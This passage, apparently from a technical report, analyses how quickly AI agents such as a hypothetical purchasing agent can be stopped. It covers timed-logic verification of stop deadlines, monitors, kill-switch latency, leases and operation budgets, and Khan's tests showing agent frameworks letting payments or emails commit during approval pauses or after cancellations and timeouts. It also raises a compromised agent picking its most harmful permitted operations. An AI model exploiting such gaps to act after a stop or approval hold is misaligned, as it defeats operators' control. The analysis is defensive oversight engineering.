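A model can pass the check because of a modelling error. Suppose the modeller writes the invariant w ≤ 30 for a busy worker, as above, but mistypes the guard so that the worker may commit only when w ≥ 31. At w = 30 the worker can neither stay busy nor leave that state. All clocks in the model advance together, so time stops for every component. No payment ever commits, and the observer never reaches Bad. The model checker therefore confirms the commit deadline for d = 45, and it would also confirm it for d = 1. Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction, and the result is useless to the company even though it is correct for the model.

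Time can also fail to advance because the model performs infinitely many steps in a finite period, for example if the dispatcher can read the flag again and again with no time between readings. This is called Zeno behaviour. Dong and colleagues exclude both problems by explicitly assuming that the robot can always wait while time passes and that it makes only finitely many moves in any bounded period.

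Such an assumption needs testing because the clock in a model, unlike a real one, may stop. The modeller can use the model checker to test whether z can exceed 45 and whether the accountant can press the button. The failed check for d = 44 also helps, because its counterexample shows that the model can run for at least 44.8 seconds after the order and that payments can commit in it.

### Where the seconds come from

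The proof for d = 45 assumes the figures of 5, 10 and 30 seconds. If the bank sometimes needs 40 seconds to commit a payment, the real stop window can last 55 seconds. A 30-second timeout in the worker would not fix this unless the payment order also carried an expiry time that the bank enforces. *FAOPs* requires an enforceable limit for every action because a service may never reply and a person may never answer.

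If the stop signal can take arbitrarily long to arrive, as it can over an ordinary internet connection, the company can't guarantee any deadline d. For any d, there is a possible trace in which the signal takes d + 1 seconds and a payment commits half a second before the signal arrives. The company can avoid relying on the signal by giving the agent a permission that expires unless somebody renews it, so that a lost connection also stops the agent.

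Companies usually have measurements rather than guaranteed limits. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a roadside computer could decide whether to let an emergency vehicle change a traffic light. They report the delay as a distribution and state that it is not a worst-case bound. Suppose the purchasing company knows that 99% of its calls finish within 30 seconds. If 20 calls are in flight when the stop order goes out, and their durations are independent, the chance that all of them finish in time is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so nearly one stop in five would overrun. In practice, slow calls tend to occur together when the bank is overloaded, so most stops would have a better chance than this of finishing in time, and a few would have a much worse one.

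Measurements can prove that the bound d is too small, but they can't prove that it is large enough. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* shows that, for response times in general, once a trace contains a response longer than some value, the maximum stays above that value. One 50-second stop therefore disproves a bound of 45 seconds, but the next stop could still exceed that bound after a thousand that took 40. A company that has only measurements can still make a claim about probabilities, and the statistical version of UPPAAL is designed for such claims.

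Some deadlines vary from case to case. In the traffic-light study, the time available for a decision is the vehicle's distance divided by its speed when it makes the request. If the vehicle is 150 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, the decision can take up to 10 seconds. At twice the speed, it can take up to 5. Nikou and colleagues call this an upper limit because the lights also need time to change. The intervals in an MTL formula contain fixed numbers, so one formula cannot cover every vehicle.

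The same difficulty arises with the purchasing agent's future-dated transfers, because the time left to revoke one depends on the date in the payment order. An observer can handle this by storing the deadline in a variable when the agent schedules the payment, provided the variable has a limited range of values.

### What is decidable

A problem is *decidable* if some procedure always ends with the right answer. *TEMPORA* (Akshay, Contractor and colleagues, 2025) summarises the known results on model checking for MTL in general, over traces made up of separate events. The problem is undecidable for infinite traces. It is decidable for finite traces, but the worst-case effort grows like the Ackermann function, which is faster than any exponential.

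The trouble comes from exact intervals such as [45,45], which means "exactly 45 seconds later". To check such a requirement, a program may have to remember any number of events from the past 45 seconds. In 1996, Alur, Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger argued for giving up exact intervals. The resulting language, metric interval temporal logic (MITL), is decidable. It can express stop deadlines, because they require something to happen within d seconds or not to happen after d seconds, never at exactly d. All of the formulas above belong to MITL when d is greater than zero.

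Recent tools have made MITL more practical. In tests on 72 formulas, Akshay and colleagues' program was faster than the best earlier tool on every formula for finite traces and on all but two for infinite traces. Its translation is simplest for formulas whose inner operators refer to the past. The commit deadline can be restated in an equivalent form of this type: whenever an effect commits, no stop order was issued more than d seconds earlier. A program can check this at the moment of the commit, without waiting for later events.

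### What a monitor can detect

A company can also run a *monitor*, a program that watches the real agent and reports violations, instead of checking a model in advance. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) shows which MTL requirements a monitor can check. Its example of one that a monitor can't check is "every request is eventually followed by a grant". The monitor can't safely report a violation, because a grant might still come, or success, because a later request might go unanswered.

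For a requirement written in metric temporal logic (MTL), a simple rule can show what a monitor is able to detect. The rule applies once the formula is rewritten using only "until" and "not". If every "until" without a time limit is inside an odd number of negations, a monitor can detect every violation. If every such "until" is inside an even number, a monitor can detect every case in which the requirement is satisfied.

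The halting deadline contains only one "until" without a time limit, which comes from the outer G. Because "always A" means "not (eventually not A)", this "until" is inside one negation, so a monitor can detect every missed halting deadline. In the commit deadline and the gate rule, every "until" without a time limit is also inside an odd number of negations. "Every stop order eventually leads to a halt" has one such "until" inside an odd number of negations and another inside an even number, so the negation-counting rule provides no monitor for it.

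A monitor for these deadlines can report failure but never final success, because another stop order may always come. For a single stop order, it can sometimes confirm success. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) uses a version of MTL with only finite intervals, in which every formula has a horizon, a time after which the verdict is certain. The horizon for a single halting deadline is 45 seconds. The commit deadline has no horizon unless the company replaces ∞ with a finite bound such as one day, and the monitor would then miss a transfer dated three days ahead.

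The monitor also needs its own timer. An agent that crashes silently produces no more events, so a monitor that runs only when an event arrives would do nothing at second 45. The first sign that the commit deadline has failed is the late payment itself, so preventing the payment requires a check before the commit, as in a gate.

Researchers have begun to monitor AI agents with timed logics. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies a timed logic with variables to recorded tool calls. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) compares a timed monitor with an engine that checks the order of events but not the time between them. Across 18 traces of medical evacuation missions, the timed monitor reported violations at six points, and the untimed engine detected five of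 the six. The simplest checks took about 1.4 microseconds each, negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to reply.

Most verification of language-model agents nevertheless uses untimed logic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists six systems built on linear temporal logic, which counts steps instead of seconds. *Agentproof* (2026), a tool that checks agent workflows, uses a subset of the same logic. All 15 practical safety policies in its evaluation can be expressed in that subset, so none of them can have been a deadline in seconds.

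Checks of industrial equipment do not always include a stopping deadline either. *Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) uses UPPAAL to check a motor drive's safe-stop function. The model includes start-up delays, but the fault query confirms only that the motor eventually shuts down. Robotics has more convenient tools for timed requirements. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses a language in which an engineer can mark a requirement as timed or untimed. If it is marked as neither, both versions are checked.

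Nobody seems to have published a timed-automaton check of an AI agent's stop deadline. The main obstacle is probably finding limits on network delay and call duration that anyone would be willing to guarantee. This is much harder than the mathematics, which for the purchasing agent requires only four small components and one reachability search.

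## How long a stop takes and how much is committed meanwhile

The timed automaton's 45-second bound for the purchasing agent is the sum of three delays: the time the stop order takes to get from the accountant's button to the stop flag (*propagation*), the wait until the dispatcher next reads the flag, and the duration of the longest call that a worker cannot interrupt.

5 + 10 + 30 = 45 seconds

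This sum excludes payments the agent makes while the accountant is noticing the problem and deciding to act, though those payments also add to the loss.

### When two delays are the same delay

Suppose the company changes the design so that each worker reads the flag itself right before starting a call. Joshi lists this as one of two options for a harness. The other is to check once per step, which adds less overhead but can let a tool start after the stop.

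A busy worker in the new design cannot read the flag until its call ends, so the wait for the next check and the rest of the call are the same period and count only once. In the worst case, a worker finds the flag clear at second 4.9, starts a payment and commits it at second 34.9. The bound is therefore 5 + 30 = 35 seconds. Adding another 30 seconds for the wait between checks would count the same time twice and give 65.

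One can avoid this mistake by finding the longest time between a check that finds no stop and the last effect that check allows. For the dispatcher, this is 40 seconds, because it can hand out a call 10 seconds after such a check and the call can run for another 30. For a worker that checks for itself, it is 30 seconds. In both designs, the upper bound on the time a stop takes is this interval plus the propagation time.

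By the same sum, shortening the longest call to 10 seconds would help more than having the dispatcher read the flag every second instead of every ten. The shorter call would lower the bound from 45 seconds to 25, while the more frequent reads would lower it from 45 to 36.

### How the order reaches the software

Propagation may take longer than five seconds. Many companies would build the stop flag on a *feature flag* service, which lets staff switch parts of a program on and off without releasing a new version. A blog post, tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met*, follows a change through such a service. The change reaches the service in about 0.2 seconds and its regional copies in another 1 to 3 seconds. Servers that store copies close to users may keep serving the old value for 30 to 60 seconds. The agent's program typically checks the current value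 once every 60 seconds.

These are the blog's typical values, not measurements. At their upper ends they add up to about 123 seconds, nearly three times the purchasing agent's stop window. A single trial would probably show a much shorter delay, because someone who presses the button at a random moment in a 60-second cycle waits 30 seconds on average. A company could therefore time its switch at about one minute when the worst case is two.

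The blog recommends repeating such trials every quarter. It also recommends that the instructions for staff on duty include the expected delay and how long to wait before trying another method. This is good advice, as long as the company also works out the worst case from the settings.

A service can also push a change to every program over an open connection, which takes between a few milliseconds and a few seconds. But a program that has lost its connection won't receive the change, so programs still need to check for changes at intervals or stop when the connection fails.

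A stop can also be delayed if its message joins the same queue as the agent's ordinary work, because it then arrives only after everything ahead of it. An out-of-control agent may have a very long queue. One of the designs Joshi lists avoids this delay by sending the stop as a separate kind of request that goes ahead of the queue.

### Cooperative cancellation, safe points and forced termination

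Once the stop order arrives, the software has to deal with work in progress. Under *cooperative cancellation*, the running code ends itself when it next checks for a stop request. A *safe point* is a moment the designer has chosen at which the code can stop without leaving work half done. *Forced termination* ends the code at whatever point it has reached, without waiting for it to check for a request.

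CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three cancellation modes in Eino, a framework for building agents in the Go programming language. One cancels immediately, another waits for the current model call to finish, and the third waits for all current tool calls to finish so that their side effects are complete. A developer can combine the two waiting modes, and Eino then cancels at whichever safe point comes first.

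Waiting for tool calls to finish avoids leaving any half done, but the purchasing agent would then complete the forged payments. This would still satisfy Khan's requirement that no effect occur after the caller observes the stop, because the caller would observe it only after the last payment.

An agent stuck in a long call may never reach a safe point. CloudWeGo therefore advises developers to set a timeout with either waiting mode (5 seconds in its example), after which Eino switches to immediate cancellation. Immediate cancellation doesn't kill a running tool, because Go has no command for killing a function from outside. A payment tool that ignores the cancellation signal could still commit the payment.

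Two of Eino's defaults also matter to the accountant. A cancellation applies only to the main agent, not to agents it runs as tools, unless the developer asks for both. CloudWeGo recommends leaving this option off when in doubt. That is the wrong default for an agent that can pay invoices, though it may suit a user who has changed their mind about a question. If the developer has configured Eino to save its progress, it automatically resumes the interrupted work the next time it starts, unless the developer has told it not to save when it stops.

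Operating systems let an operator either request that a program stop or force it to. On Linux, the TERM signal is a request, and the program can clean up after receiving it or ignore it. The program can do neither with a KILL signal, because the operating system ends the process itself.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, puts programs in *pods*, groups of containers that share a machine. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, when a pod is deleted, the system normally sends TERM, waits for a grace period of 30 seconds, and then sends KILL to whatever is still running. If a clean-up command is still running when the grace period ends, it can get 2 more seconds.

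The grace period limits how long the process runs, but not what it does in that time. A well-written worker would finish its current payment and accept no others, but one that ignored TERM could keep starting payments for 30 seconds.

The wait can last longer than those 30 seconds. If the Kubernetes program that manages the machine restarts during the wait, the full grace period begins again. A restart after 29 seconds could therefore let a worker run for about 59 seconds, and another restart could extend that further.

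An operator can force the deletion, but Kubernetes then removes the pod from its central records without waiting for confirmation that the process has ended, so the process may still be running.

A configured timeout needs testing for the same reason. In one of Joshi's runs, a command had a 3-second limit, and the harness reported that it had timed out. The command still ran to completion and held up the agent for 45 seconds. This was a single run on Joshi's own harness, but it shows that someone could calculate a stop window correctly from the settings and still get the wrong answer because the software does not enforce them.

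### Stopping a fleet

When a company stops many agents at once, the full stop takes as long as the slowest agent takes. Fifty purchasing agents that receive the stop command together can all stop within 45 seconds. If a script waits for each agent to stop before stopping the next, the last may not stop for 37.5 minutes (50 × 45 seconds).

Some systems stop their components in a set order. Kubernetes delays the TERM signal to certain helper containers, called sidecars, until the last main container has ended. If a sidecar sends the agent's email, it can keep sending queued messages while the main program shuts down, but only until the grace period ends.

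Perez notes that an effective stop may require action at several places controlled by different parties. For the purchasing agent, these could include the model's provider, the company's own servers and the firm that runs its mail. The accountant should contact all of them at once. If one of them doesn't answer, there is no limit on how long the stop could take.

### How many effects fit in the window

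To limit the number of payments in a stop window, the company needs to know how quickly a worker can make them. Suppose at least p seconds pass between one worker's commits. The most it can fit into L seconds is

floor(L/p) + 1,

where "floor" means rounding down. The extra 1 is there because the first commit can happen right at the start of the window.

With p = 2 and L = 45, a worker can commit at seconds 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 44, which makes 23 commits. Twenty workers can make at most 20 × 23 = 460 commits.

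This formula uses only the length of the window and the spacing, so it holds for any design in which those two figures are right. The purchasing agent's design allows a lower limit because the dispatcher hands out nothing after second 15. By then each worker can have made up to 8 commits, and it can then finish only the one call it still has. The limit is therefore 9 commits per worker, or 180 in total.

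The spacing between payments has to be enforced, and a minimum call duration of 2 seconds is enough if every payment commits at the end of its call. But if one payment commits at the end of its call and the next commits at the start of the following call, the two can be almost simultaneous.

The expected number of payments is usually far smaller than the maximum. If each worker makes one payment a minute on average, 20 workers make about 15 in 45 seconds. A typical stop would let through fewer, because it takes less than 45 seconds and the workers go idle one by one. The company can use the expected number to set aside money for ordinary incidents, but it has to use the maximum when it makes a promise about the worst case.

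An agent that needs stopping may also be working faster than usual. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), a study of how to withdraw permissions from fast agents, includes one simulation in which agents normally act in about 70% of time steps and then jump to 12 operations per step. An estimate of the damage based on their normal rate would be about 17 times too low.

The company should weight both numbers by the value of the payments. If the bank refuses any payment above €5,000, the purchasing agent's 180 payments can cost at most €900,000. If the average invoice is €400, the expected 15 payments come to €6,000. Without a cap on each payment, limiting the count does little to limit the loss, because one payment of €1 million would cost more than 180 payments of €5,000. The company should also separate payments it can probably recover from those it can't.

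Some effects cost so little that it hardly matters how many occur before the stop. In an example from tianpan.co, an agent makes 50 calls a second to an outside service at five cents each. This costs $2.50 a second, so a 45-second stop window would cost $112.50.

A kill switch that takes 45 seconds to act can still prevent later forged payments, even though it is too slow to prevent the first. The blog therefore goes too far when it argues that a feature has no kill switch if it can do its damage before the switch acts.

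### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of an automated trading system for about 45 minutes. The system did not include a language model. This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order. Knight agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

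The system, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. A few days earlier, Knight had begun installing new code on the system's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function, so orders with that setting activated it on the missed server.

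The old function had counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counting elsewhere in 2005 and hadn't retested the function, which now sent orders without stopping.

SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost more than $460 million. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

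The 45 minutes were not a stop window in the sense used here, because much of that time evidently went on finding out what was wrong. The order doesn't record when anyone decided to disconnect SMARS. Knight had received a warning before trading began. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in SMARS, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

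When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff could see a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the monitoring program did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. It also had no link to the system that sent orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop orders. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

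Knight also had not given its technicians guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. They looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse by activating the old function there too.

Four million trades in 45 minutes is about 1,500 a second. If the trades and the loss had been spread evenly, a stop that began at the opening and took 45 seconds would have let through about 67,000 trades and cost about $7.7 million. This is a very rough estimate, because the loss depended on share prices and on how Knight disposed of its positions. Still, disconnecting SMARS early would have saved Knight far more than a switch that worked a few seconds faster. An automatic limit on outgoing orders could have worked before anyone diagnosed the problem.

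### Leases

A stop order is useless if it cannot reach the agent. With a *lease*, a permission that expires unless renewed, the company can still stop the agent by refusing the next renewal.

A stop takes at most the lease's duration, plus any clock error, plus the length of the longest call the agent has already been permitted to start. Suppose the purchasing agent's workers hold 20-second leases and check them before each call, their clocks can be 1 second behind the issuer's, and their longest call takes 30 seconds. A worker can start its last call 21 seconds after the final renewal and commit 30 seconds later, so everything has stopped within 51 seconds of that renewal. If the accountant's order takes 5 seconds to reach the issuer, everything has stopped within 56 seconds of the order.

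This is longer than 45 seconds, but it holds even if someone cuts the cable to the workers. It requires each lease to have a fixed expiry time. If a lease instead lasts 20 seconds from receipt, a renewal that is delayed in the network for a minute starts its 20 seconds a minute late.

Shorter leases stop an unreachable agent sooner, but they also allow a shorter outage of the lease issuer to halt healthy agents. If agents renew their 20-second leases every 10 seconds, an outage can begin to halt them after 10 seconds.

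*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* points out that an agent's actions can go ahead after its lease expires if the agent has already used its permission to create another permission, start a job that runs on its own, or prepare an action that no longer checks the permission when it commits. A shorter lease would not fix this. The lease's time bound holds only if these later steps also depend on the lease.

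### Operation budgets

A fast agent can do a lot during even a short lease. Parakhin, an engineer at Okta, which sells login and access software, proposes counting operations instead of seconds. The agent receives a credential that is valid for n operations. After using them up, it has to ask the issuer for a new credential, and the issuer refuses if it has recorded a stop.

This limits the damage an agent can do after the issuer withdraws permission. If the agent has used k of its n operations by then, it can perform at most n − k more before it must ask again, which is never more than n. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't exceed it.

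Parakhin borrows the idea from computer processors, which keep local copies of data and have to find out when those copies are out of date. The study compares the budget with a lease and two other ways of withdrawing permission. In the *eager* approach, the issuer immediately notifies every agent and waits for acknowledgements, so one offline agent can hold up the process. In the *lazy* approach, agents check at intervals whether their permission still stands.

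Parakhin simulated the four strategies in three scenarios, ten times each, for a total of 120 runs. The figures below are the average numbers of operations after permission had been withdrawn:

| Strategy | Limit | One fast agent | Ten slower agents | Five agents with a sudden burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | speed × network delay | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| Lazy | speed × (network delay + time between checks) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
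| Lease | speed × lease duration | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| Operation budget | n per credential | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The fast agent performed 100 operations per time step and was limited by either a budget of 50 operations or a lease of 60 time steps. The lease allowed 6,000 operations, 120 times as many as the budget. For the slower agents, which each had a budget of 60 operations, the choice between a budget and a lease made little difference.

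The comparison with leases depends heavily on the settings. In the scenario with slower agents, permission was withdrawn at step 100 and the leases expired at step 120. In the burst scenario, leases lasted 3,000 steps but the simulation lasted only 300, so no lease could expire. The 184-fold advantage that Parakhin reports there results mostly from that choice.

No run exceeded its limit. This is some evidence that the simulator is correct, but little evidence about real agents, because the simulator enforces the counting rule that the proof assumes. Parakhin also reports that predicted and observed numbers match exactly for the fast agent. But the prediction for the lazy strategy uses a network delay of 1 step, while the scenario specifies 5. With a delay of 5, the limit would be 2,800, above the observed 2,400.

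Smaller budgets need more frequent renewals. With n = 50, 2% of operations need a renewal, and with n = 10, 10% do. Parakhin finds that when n is below about 5, the overhead approaches that of the eager strategy. Even frequent renewals would barely slow the purchasing agent. If a renewal takes a tenth of a second and a payment takes at least 2 seconds, renewing after every third payment slows a worker by less than 2%.

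Parakhin advises against time-limited credentials for any agent that performs more than about 10 operations a second. For slower agents, such a credential, or lease, can be a tighter limit than a budget on the number of operations. A purchasing worker that commits at most once every 2 seconds can start at most 31 commits during a 60-second lease, fewer than a budget of 50 would allow.

The theorem's limit covers only payments made after the issuer withdraws permission, so the company still has to add those made while the order is on its way. A worker can make 3 payments in those 5 seconds. With a budget of n = 3, it can then make at most 3 more. The agent's 20 workers can therefore make at most 20 × 6 = 120 payments in total, compared with 180 without a budget.

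The limit also applies to each credential separately, so 50 agents with a budget of 100 operations each can perform a total of 5,000 after a stop. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents that make purchases can share one limit. Before each purchase, the system reserves part of the permitted quantity, which no other agent can then use.

Parakhin acknowledges that the budget limits the number of operations but not their impact. A compromised agent could choose the n most harmful operations available to it. A budget in euros would be better for payments, since it would limit the total paid, whether in one large payment or many small ones. An operation budget also sets no time limit, so an agent with one operation left could make its last payment a month after the stop, unless its credential has expired by then.

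## What agent frameworks do after an approval pause, cancellation or timeout

The stop windows calculated so far assume that the stop function works. Most companies don't write that function themselves but build agents with a *framework*, a library that already contains the loop around the model, along with approval steps, cancellation and parallel branches. Khan's *Stop Means Stop*, a preprint from July 2026, tested these functions in six open-source frameworks and found that none of the frameworks held effects back in every test.

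### What Khan tested

Khan's tests check four clauses:

1. While a run waits for approval, nothing that the approval is meant to control executes.
2. An effect that a person rejects never executes.
3. When a run resumes after a pause, each effect executes at most once.
4. After the caller sees a cancellation or timeout, nothing more lands.

Khan takes these clauses from function names and documentation, which imply them but don't explicitly guarantee them. For example, LangChain's *add human in the loop*, a guide to an early release of the LangGraph framework, says that interrupts "indefinitely pause graph execution until you resume". A developer could reasonably conclude that the whole graph waits. Khan therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between expected and actual behaviour, and leaves the maintainers to judge which are bugs.

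The tests use *probes*, short programs that replace the language model with a fixed script. Each probe starts some work, triggers a pause, cancellation or timeout, and then compares a log of the effects with what the caller saw. Because the script never varies, a failure must come from the framework, not a model's odd choice. Khan got the same verdict for each test in at least three separate computing environments.

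| Framework | Another branch acts during an approval pause | Effect repeated on resume | Effect after cancellation | Effect after timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes for threads, no for coroutines | Yes |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes for threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes for threads, no for coroutines | Yes |
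| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes for threads, no for coroutines | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step to test | Not tested | Yes | The effect lands before the caller hears of the timeout |

CrewAI 1.15.1, the version Khan tested, asked for human feedback only after a tool had run, so Khan could not test the first two clauses on it. This may have changed by version 1.15.28, for which a survey of framework controls in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) lists a hook that runs before each tool call. A developer could build an approval step on such a hook, but the survey draws on documentation and released code, so it does not show whether parallel calls would wait for approval.

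Khan wrote the paper alone and also offers a tool that repairs the failures, so an independent check would be valuable. Khan plans to publish the probes and raw logs when the paper is accepted, and anyone could then rerun the probes.

### A parallel branch that acts during the pause

Suppose the purchasing agent wants to pay an invoice for €9,000 and email the supplier that the money is on its way. The company requires approval for large payments but not for emails. In LangGraph, the events could go like this:

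1. The workflow splits into a payment branch and an email branch.
2. LangGraph starts both in the same *superstep*, a round in which every step that is ready runs in parallel.
3. The payment branch reaches its approval step and suspends itself.
4. The email branch carries on and sends the email.
5. The superstep ends, and LangGraph returns control to the program that shows the accountant the approval request.
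6. The accountant sees that the invoice is forged and rejects it.

The company keeps its €9,000, but the second branch has already promised the money in writing. If that branch had paid a deposit instead, the deposit would be gone. Both clauses fail, because a rejection cannot prevent what has already happened.

The accountant could not have prevented this by answering faster, because the email goes out at step 4, before anybody can see the approval request. Khan checked this by varying the pause from 0 to 2 seconds, with 20 runs at each of five settings, and the parallel effect happened in every run. In another test, a tool sent a real web request to a local server. The request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection, which was the delay Khan had scripted for the person's reply.

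Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which effects execute during an approval pause. Each had between three and eight steps, one approval step in a random position and up to three steps with effects. All 577 effects in the same superstep as the approval executed during the pause. None of the 331 parallel effects scheduled for later supersteps did, because LangGraph starts no new superstep while it waits for approval. The 363 effects after the approval on its own branch did not execute during the pause either.

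An approval step holds back whatever depends on it, so a developer who puts an approval in front of each consequential action, instead of one approval on one branch, should be much safer. But LangGraph has an open issue about steps with two pending approvals, which run again after the person has answered only one.

The other frameworks run parallel work in different ways. LlamaIndex Workflows reacts to events, Microsoft's framework passes messages between handlers, and the OpenAI Agents SDK executes several tool calls from one model reply. The same failure appeared in all of them, so it is unlikely to be a bug in one scheduler.

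Khan argues that when branches can act independently and an approval suspends only its own branch, there are only three options. The framework can make the other branches wait, which gives up parallel work, or it can let them act during the pause. The third option, which Khan proposes as the fix, is to have something outside the schedule check each effect before it commits. None of the six frameworks makes the other branches wait, presumably because parallel work is one of the main reasons to use them.

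### An effect repeated on resume

Suppose an agent pays a €300 deposit and then asks the accountant to approve the balance, all in a single step. When the accountant approves it the next morning, LangGraph restarts the step from its first line, so the agent pays the deposit again. When the agent reaches the approval request again, LangGraph supplies the stored answer and the step continues.

The accountant could cause a second deposit by rejecting the balance as well as by approving it. The guide *Human-in-the-Loop Patterns* explains that LangGraph doesn't distinguish between "approve" and "reject" and hands either answer to the paused step.

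The same guide wrongly says that a resumed step continues from the approval request and "does not re-run from the top". In all 1,000 of Khan's random workflows, the approval step ran again from the top, and LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour. A developer who trusted the guide would see no reason to protect the deposit.

These workflows did not repeat effects from other steps that had already finished, so the simplest precaution is to pay the deposit in a separate step that finishes before the approval step begins. An idempotency key also helps if it stays the same when the step runs again, as a key built from the invoice number does. If the step generated a new key on each run, the bank would treat the second payment as new.

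Three frameworks avoid the problem by keeping a record of finished work. Microsoft's framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK store completed results in the data they use to resume, and LlamaIndex Workflows restores its progress from a saved context. The probe for Microsoft's framework did not show the problem even when a new process resumed from a saved checkpoint.

However, frameworks must write saved progress to disk in the right order. Khan reported that a crash while LangGraph is saving can make an effect happen twice on one computer and only once on another. Several other developers reproduced the fault on different operating systems, and maintainers or community members have proposed three fixes. Of the faults in the paper, this one has the strongest independent confirmation, although it occurs only if the crash comes at a particular moment.

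After a crash, a framework can also avoid guessing whether an interrupted call took effect. Joshi describes harnesses that log each consequential call before starting it. If the log contains a call without a result, the harness either gives the model the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating" or waits for a person to resolve it. This suits payments well, because re-running the step assumes that the first payment failed, and a wrong assumption there costs more than wrongly assuming it succeeded.

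### Work that outlives a cancellation

Whether a tool's action still takes effect after a cancellation depends mostly on how the tool's code runs. Khan ran the same logic in different ways and got different results, even within one framework.

In Python, a *coroutine* is a function that can pause at marked points, for instance while it waits for a reply from the network. A scheduler called the event loop runs many coroutines in turn and regains control whenever one pauses. To cancel a coroutine, the event loop raises an error at the point where the coroutine paused. The lines after that point never run unless the code catches the error and carries on. Cancellation prevented the effect in the three frameworks where Khan tested Python coroutines.

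A *thread* is a separate line of execution that the operating system schedules. Frameworks run ordinary functions in threads because these functions have no marked points and would otherwise block the event loop. Python has no safe way to end a thread from outside. When a user cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for the thread and reports the cancellation, but the thread keeps running. A thread that was about to pay an invoice will still pay it. All five Python frameworks behaved this way.

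JavaScript has coroutine-like functions too, but they return *promises*, objects that represent a future result. A promise has no cancel command. A program can send an *AbortSignal*, a notice that the work is no longer wanted, but the code doing the work has to check for it. In LangGraph.js, the caller saw the run end, but the tool had not checked for the signal and completed its effect anyway. The same logic had stopped cleanly as a Python coroutine.

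This makes the result hard for a developer to predict. If someone rewrites the payment tool as an ordinary function because the bank's library does not support coroutines, the cancel button will look the same and report the same thing, but it will no longer prevent the payment. A test that covers only the old version will not reveal the change.

Even a clean cancellation does not withdraw a payment order that the coroutine has already sent. It only stops the coroutine from waiting for the bank's answer. The probes do not measure this limit.

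Outside Khan's six frameworks, Zhan and colleagues' survey lists the same split for AutoGen 0.7.5, which cancels coroutine tools but lets ordinary functions run to the end. Joshi's harness let a command finish after Ctrl-C. A test of the stop function also failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi never found the cause. The probes' perfect consistency may therefore be partly due to their fixed timing, and a real system could be less consistent.

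Cancelling one agent also doesn't stop other agents from acting on output they have already read. In a smart-home test, Zhan and colleagues gave a planning agent a corrupted schedule. When they blocked that agent's output 15 seconds after an assistant had begun to use the schedule, 13 unwanted lamp commands per run still went through, the same number as with no intervention. They also tested the native controls of LangGraph and A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. These controls either contained at most a third of the faults or preserved at most 16% of the healthy work without redoing it.

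### An effect that lands after a timeout

A timeout is a cancellation triggered by a clock, but the frameworks' responses to timeouts varied more than the split between threads and coroutines would explain.

The tested versions of LangGraph for Python and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run, so Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program, as developers commonly do. The program reported a timeout, but a thread kept running and its action took effect afterwards. LangGraph.js failed in the same way.

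CrewAI's own time limit fails differently. CrewAI waits for the tool to finish and take effect, and only then reports a timeout. This technically satisfies the fourth clause, since nothing happens after the caller sees the timeout. But it is hardly better for the accountant, because a payment with a 10-second limit can still go through at 40 seconds, and the program is stuck until then. Joshi's harness overran its own time limit in much the same way.

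The OpenAI Agents SDK makes the problem clearer to developers than the other frameworks do. It cancels coroutine tools at the deadline. If a developer sets a time limit on an ordinary function, it raises an error when the developer defines the tool, before the agent runs.

*The Streaming Response That Committed Before the User Said Yes* (2026), a blog post, refers to an open bug report about this framework. According to the post, Python's standard cancellation functions cannot stop a *streamed* run, in which results arrive piece by piece, so the work continues after a timeout. This needs checking, but if it is correct, the clean result does not extend to streamed runs.

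### How often models create the conditions

The probes show what a framework permits. A branch can act during an approval pause only if it runs in parallel with the paused one. In many agents, that depends on whether the model requests several tool calls in one reply or one at a time.

Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two harmless lookup tools, and ran each task 100 times per model. Khan measured how often the model requested the consequential call together with a lookup. In the first attempt, Khan sent all requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many model providers, and three of the five models almost never combined calls.

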